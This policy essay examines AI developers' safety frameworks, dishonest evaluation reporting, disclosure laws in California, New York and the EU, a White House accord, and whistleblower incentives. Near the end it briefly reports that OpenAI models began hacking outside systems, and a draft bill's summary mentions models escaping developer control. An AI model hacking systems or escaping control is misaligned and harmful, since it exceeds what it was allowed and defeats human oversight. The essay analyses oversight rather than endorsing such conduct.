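| Trigger stated in advance | Written descriptions of abilities; a doubling of progress for automated research | Written descriptions of High and Critical abilities | Written descriptions of critical capability levels |
| Breach visible to outsiders | Partly, through Risk Reports | Partly, through system cards | Partly, through model cards and reports |
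| Outside judge | The Trust can demand a review, but company leaders decide | No; leaders decide, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight by a board committee | No; internal councils decide |
| Cost of rewriting | Mostly reputation | Mostly reputation | Mostly reputation |
| If competitors lack safeguards | Industry-wide recommendations don't bind Anthropic | OpenAI may lower its requirements, on conditions | Google's adoption of the measures may depend on other developers |

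All three companies decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold, and they can change their frameworks. Laws in California and the European Union now impose some duties related to such frameworks, so companies face greater consequences for ignoring them.

OpenAI's competitor clause is the most precise. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and announce the change, which would let outsiders see that it is using the clause. Google DeepMind says more generally that its measures protect society only if other developers take similar ones, and that whether it adopts them may depend on whether others do.

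Even OpenAI's conditions allow standards to fall far. Suppose its filters stop 95% of attacks and a careless rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be stronger than the rival. A third company with the same clause could then point to the rival and drop to 55%. Both companies would have kept their promises, but the weakest developer would have set the standard for everyone. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but each company would judge for itself whether it had met it. A dishonest company would also have a reason to exaggerate its rivals' carelessness. Anthropic has a promise that works in the opposite direction, to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar or lower cost.

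OpenAI's delay of GPT-6 Astra is the best public example of a company following such a framework to its own disadvantage. But the same framework could not settle OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex, because it gave nobody outside OpenAI the authority to decide which safeguards a High rating required.

### How well companies keep their promises

Few researchers have measured compliance systematically, and most of what they can measure is disclosure. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed scoring guide to assess public evidence that 16 companies had kept eight promises the US government negotiated with them from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was just over 50%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

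A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company might have excellent security and still score zero because it doesn't describe it. The opposite error is more worrying if the developer is the adversary, because a company could earn a high score by publishing a false account of what it does. The White House promises are broader than the if-then commitments in safety frameworks, so the scores don't measure how often a company has crossed a threshold and failed to respond.

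Companies sometimes report their own lapses. In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, Anthropic listed four:

- It finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It changed the tasks in a test of autonomy without updating the policy that specified them.
- Some of its tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
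- In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin that the policy required.

Anthropic judged that all four breaches posed minimal risk. The missing elicitation techniques deserved the most attention, because testing without them could have made a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic then doubled the interval between evaluations to six months and replaced the fixed safety margin with a looser requirement. Its reasons were sensible, since rushed tests tend to be poor and nobody could calculate the margin reliably. But the company had written the rules, discovered the breaches, assessed how serious they were and relaxed two of the rules, all without an outside judge.

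The August 2026 Risk Report revealed a more serious lapse. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's biological weapons filters had not been running on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The lapse lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The policy in force for most of that time allowed Anthropic to use lighter safeguards for sufficiently trusted users if it controlled access and monitored their activity. The lapse is hard to reconcile with those conditions, because the setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging that would have flagged suspicious exchanges for review, and many of the contractors' employers could not screen out even unsophisticated attackers.

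Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts. Staff read the 62 high-risk ones that hadn't come from its own teams or deliberate safety testing, along with a sample of the rest, and found no clear misuse. The company raised its February estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low". No outsider could have discovered this breach from the products or from the February report, in which Anthropic had overlooked the contractor platforms. The company said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about.

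## Laws, penalties and whistleblowers

A company that breaks a voluntary promise mostly risks its reputation. A law can add a fine, an order to withdraw the model, or protection for an employee who reports the breach. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act already penalise some kinds of dishonest safety evidence. New York's RAISE Act will do so from 1 January 2027.

### What cheating costs

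In the simplest model of deterrence, a company that cares only about money won't cheat if:

chance of detection × penalty > gain

Suppose the company with the 200 hazardous tasks has a worldwide turnover of $40 billion a year. If it admits that its model solved 52 tasks, it will have to spend two months improving its filters before launch. If it reports 38, it can launch on time and make an extra $200 million in profit. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a regulator will find out that the report is false and prove it.

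| Law | Maximum fine | Expected fine at 5% | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $50,000 | Even 100% isn't enough |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $50,000 or $150,000 | Even 100% isn't enough |
| European Union, AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (here $1.2 billion) | $60 million | About 17% |

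A company certain to be caught in California would still gain $199 million after paying the fine. The fines could exceed the gain only if the company committed more than 200 separate violations. The European fine would deter the company only if detection became more than three times as likely.

The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, which can cost more than the fine. If withdrawal cost this company $3 billion, its expected loss with only a 5% chance of detection would rise from $60 million to $210 million, and cheating would no longer pay.

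Other laws also apply. Volkswagen's $4.3 billion settlement covered conspiracy and obstruction of justice as well as breaches of emissions rules. An AI company that knowingly lies to a US federal agency about something important can commit a crime, even if it was talking to the agency voluntarily. If it sells shares, it can also be liable to investors for false statements about safety. Individuals can go to prison too. American courts sentenced one Volkswagen employee, James Liang, to 40 months and another, Oliver Schmidt, to seven years. The threat of prison deters a manager who wants to protect a bonus much more than a fine that the shareholders will pay.

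### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and state how far third-party evaluators were involved. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

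According to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), California's approach under SB 53 is to trust companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and to give government bodies a role in verifying what they report. But SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit or give the state a right to test a model. Ziosi argues that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

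The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about a company's compliance with its framework. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This covers some manipulations better than others:

- A company that reports 38 successes instead of 52 has made a false statement.
- A company that gets scores of 17%, 22% and 26% and publishes only the 17% has arguably made a misleading one.
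- A company that stops every attempt after an hour and discloses the limit has probably done neither, even if its staff know that many tasks take two hours.
- A biased team that sincerely believes its corrections can rely on the exemption if they were reasonable.

Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could compare the two. However, only the state's attorney general can sue for a fine, and would first need some reason to investigate.

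New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments with the legislature that brought it much closer to SB 53. The version legislators passed in June allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the final amounts. Even those fines would have been too small in this example. The act still sets a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents, 72 hours compared with California's usual 15 days, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The attorney general can sue a company for making false statements or failing to file the required reports.

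Congress could override state laws like these. In June 2026, two House members from different parties released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The bill would instead require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal rules.

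### The European Union

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties began to apply in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. It can fine a company that deliberately or negligently gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request.

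The Commission's AI Office can also run its own evaluation when the company's information isn't enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. A company that refuses can face the same fine of up to 3% of turnover. The UK's AI Security Institute had no such power when Anthropic declined to submit a model to it.

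The AI Office's power to evaluate models is the strongest legal tool against a dishonest developer in any of the three jurisdictions, because the developer can't choose the evaluator or turn it away. However, the developer could still hand over a weakened copy of the model, and the AI Office would need the skill to elicit the model's full abilities.

Most developers show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories must test a model with systemic risk themselves and also have qualified independent evaluators test it. They can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The Code suggests a public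 call lasting 20 working days as one way to search.

A dishonest company could abuse either exemption. It could use a weak test to show that a new model is no more capable than the last one. It could also offer outside evaluators a low fee, two days of access and a strict confidentiality agreement, then truthfully report that nobody suitable had applied. The company does have to justify the exemption to the AI Office, which could check the terms of the offer. It also has to send the AI Office random samples of the inputs and outputs from its evaluations. These might expose a weak test, for example by showing that the model kept running out of time, but the company draws the samples itself.

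### The White House accord

The US government has mostly relied on voluntary measures. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that invites developers to give national security agencies early access to their models. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

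On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord calls for internal controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the work.

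The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. SpaceX took part in place of xAI, its subsidiary. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company would "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. The companies also agreed to set minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for the board committee to meet by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

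Each company chooses its own auditor. The auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", according to the accord's wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. The clause doesn't guarantee access to any particular model, record or employee, or require the auditor to judge whether the controls are good enough. If the company in the example raised its limit from 39 successes to 60 and then released the model, an auditor could truthfully report that the control was operating as intended.

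The auditor reports to the board committee, and the four commitments don't require anyone to publish the findings or send them to the government. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. The criticism is correct, although Desai's firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules.

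The accord has no penalty for a breach. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The task force was sterner, warning in October that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A company that lied about hiring an auditor might still break general laws against deceiving consumers or investors. The dates also help a little, because a company that has named no auditor by January will have to explain why.

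### Two federal proposals

The FRONTIER Act, from House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is the main federal bill on frontier AI. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a rival bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The dispute is partly about who may evaluate a model and when the government may stop one.

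Anthropic's draft bill would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department but not to hold a licence, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The difference matters if an evaluator might be dishonest. A licensing body can test evaluators' skill before they start work and revoke the licences of those that pass dangerous models. With registration alone, the government would know who the evaluators are but not whether they are any good. However, a slow or captured licensing body could keep out the strictest evaluators.

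The developer could also pay its evaluator, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator hoping for repeat business would still have a reason to be lenient. Evaluators that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the draft would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. A developer could postpone that warning by delaying the last access the evaluator needed to finish.

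Anthropic's draft AI bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. A judge in Washington would decide, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

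A high bar protects companies from officials who want to block a product for political reasons, and Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies". But the government would have to prove an imminent danger largely with evidence that the developer controls. If the company's own tests and its paid evaluator both reported 38 successes, the Commerce Department would have little to show the judge. A stricter rule could put the burden of proof on the company and keep the model off the market until the company had shown that the model was safe, though this would delay some safe models too.

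Hashim argues that the draft could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The June order gives the government no power to block a model, and the draft would create a narrow one. But the draft would also override some state laws, which might remove broader powers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* describes the Commerce Department as effectively the only agency that could stop a model under the draft. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise part of the text.

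### What insiders can reveal

Even a regulator with strong powers needs to know what to investigate. If the company deleted its two higher scores, an employee who watched those runs can reveal that they existed, even though no check of the published report could.

In August 2015, while Volkswagen was still giving regulators technical excuses, an employee ignored supervisors' instructions and told California officials that the cars treated emissions differently in the laboratory and on the road. Road tests had already made the regulators suspicious, but the employee could confirm that the difference was deliberate. Internal documents also revealed how Meta handled its Ad Library in Japan.

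Insiders make detection more likely. Suppose 30 of the company's employees know about the false score, and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 26% (1 − 0.99³⁰). Combined with the 5% chance that outsiders discover the fraud, the total chance of detection is about 30%, and the expected European fine is about $357 million, well above the $200 million gain. If only five people know, the chance of detection is about 10%, and cheating is still profitable. A dishonest company will therefore involve as few people as possible, which becomes easier as AI agents take over more of the testing.

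In practice, employees don't decide independently whether to complain. If a company fires the first person who does, the others may keep quiet, so the law has to protect that first person.

### Protection and its limits

SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It also bars contracts that prevent these reports. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to whoever made the report. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

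These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the computing records and notices 20 undeclared test runs may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime or breach of regulations to the government, but it may not protect one who reports a danger that breaks no law.

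SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists or third-party evaluators. An employee who told an embedded Apollo or METR team about deleted results would have no protection under this part of the law. It also doesn't protect evaluators who break a confidentiality agreement to report a danger, because they aren't the developer's employees.

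European law is broader. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects employees, contractors and former workers, including in some circumstances those who go public, for example if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. The AI Office also runs an anonymous reporting channel.

The industry's best-known dispute over confidentiality concerned OpenAI. In 2024, Vox reported that the company had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, although he stood to lose about $1.7 million. After the report, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and it released most former employees from the promise. Whistleblowers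 then complained to the US securities regulator that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from reporting to the government.

Insiders have continued to talk to the press. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the White House accord that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The two episodes show that staff may know about safety problems long before the public does, and that a contract can make it expensive to talk about them, though neither involved a faked test result.

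### Paying people to come forward

Protection from dismissal doesn't compensate whistleblowers for a ruined career, so some US agencies also pay them rewards. The securities regulator gives them 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. In 2021, the road safety regulator paid more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer who had reported safety defects.

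Copying this scheme under SB 53 would achieve little. The maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which doesn't exceed the securities regulator's threshold for a reward, and 30 percent of it is $300,000, much less than Kokotajlo stood to lose. Ten percent of the European fine in the example would be $120 million, but the AI Act has no reward scheme. American states would need either much larger fines or a separate fund, which developers could pay for through a levy.

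The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report AI dangers or violations and stop companies from making them sign these rights away. It doesn't include rewards for whistleblowers, which Brundage and colleagues propose as part of AAL-4 audits.

Rewards can attract false or exaggerated claims and lead employees to wait for a violation to grow before reporting it. Paying only when a report leads to a penalty discourages false claims, and reducing the reward for people who delayed discourages waiting. Investigators still need to check each accusation, because an employee with a grudge can mislead a regulator just as a company can. Preregistered plans and tamper-evident records make accusations much easier to check. If a plan allowed one run and the computing records show three, the investigator doesn't have to decide whether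 the employee or the company is more honest.

### Paper compliance and legal caution

Critics of disclosure laws expect companies to produce the required documents without changing how they behave. A company can meet much of SB 53 with a vague framework and a careful summary, and it can satisfy the White House accord with a narrow audit. But a published document gives employees and outsiders something to compare with the facts, as the Midas Project did with GPT-5.3-Codex. This scrutiny also gives companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks, so regulators need to set a minimum level of detail.

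Lawyers may also advise a company to say less, because 40 pages of test results are more likely to contain a misleading statement than four. Worse, staff may avoid running a test whose result they would have to disclose. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith should reassure honest companies about ordinary mistakes, but it doesn't stop them from avoiding tests, so a disclosure law works better if it also requires a minimum set of tests. Companies can give some details to the regulator in confidence, as under the European Code, which reduces the commercial harm from disclosure but leaves the public dependent on the regulator.

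The fines in California and New York are too small to deter a company, at least one that weighs only money. Defenders can reply that a finding of dishonesty would also scare off customers, help investors sue and bring in other regulators. At a 5% chance of detection, those losses would have to exceed $4 billion to deter the company in the example. They could exceed that for a company valued in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A state that wants its own fine to deter would have to tie it to turnover, as the European Union does, or to the profit from the early launch. If 30 potential whistleblowers raised the chance of detection to about 30%, a fine of three and a half times that profit would be enough.
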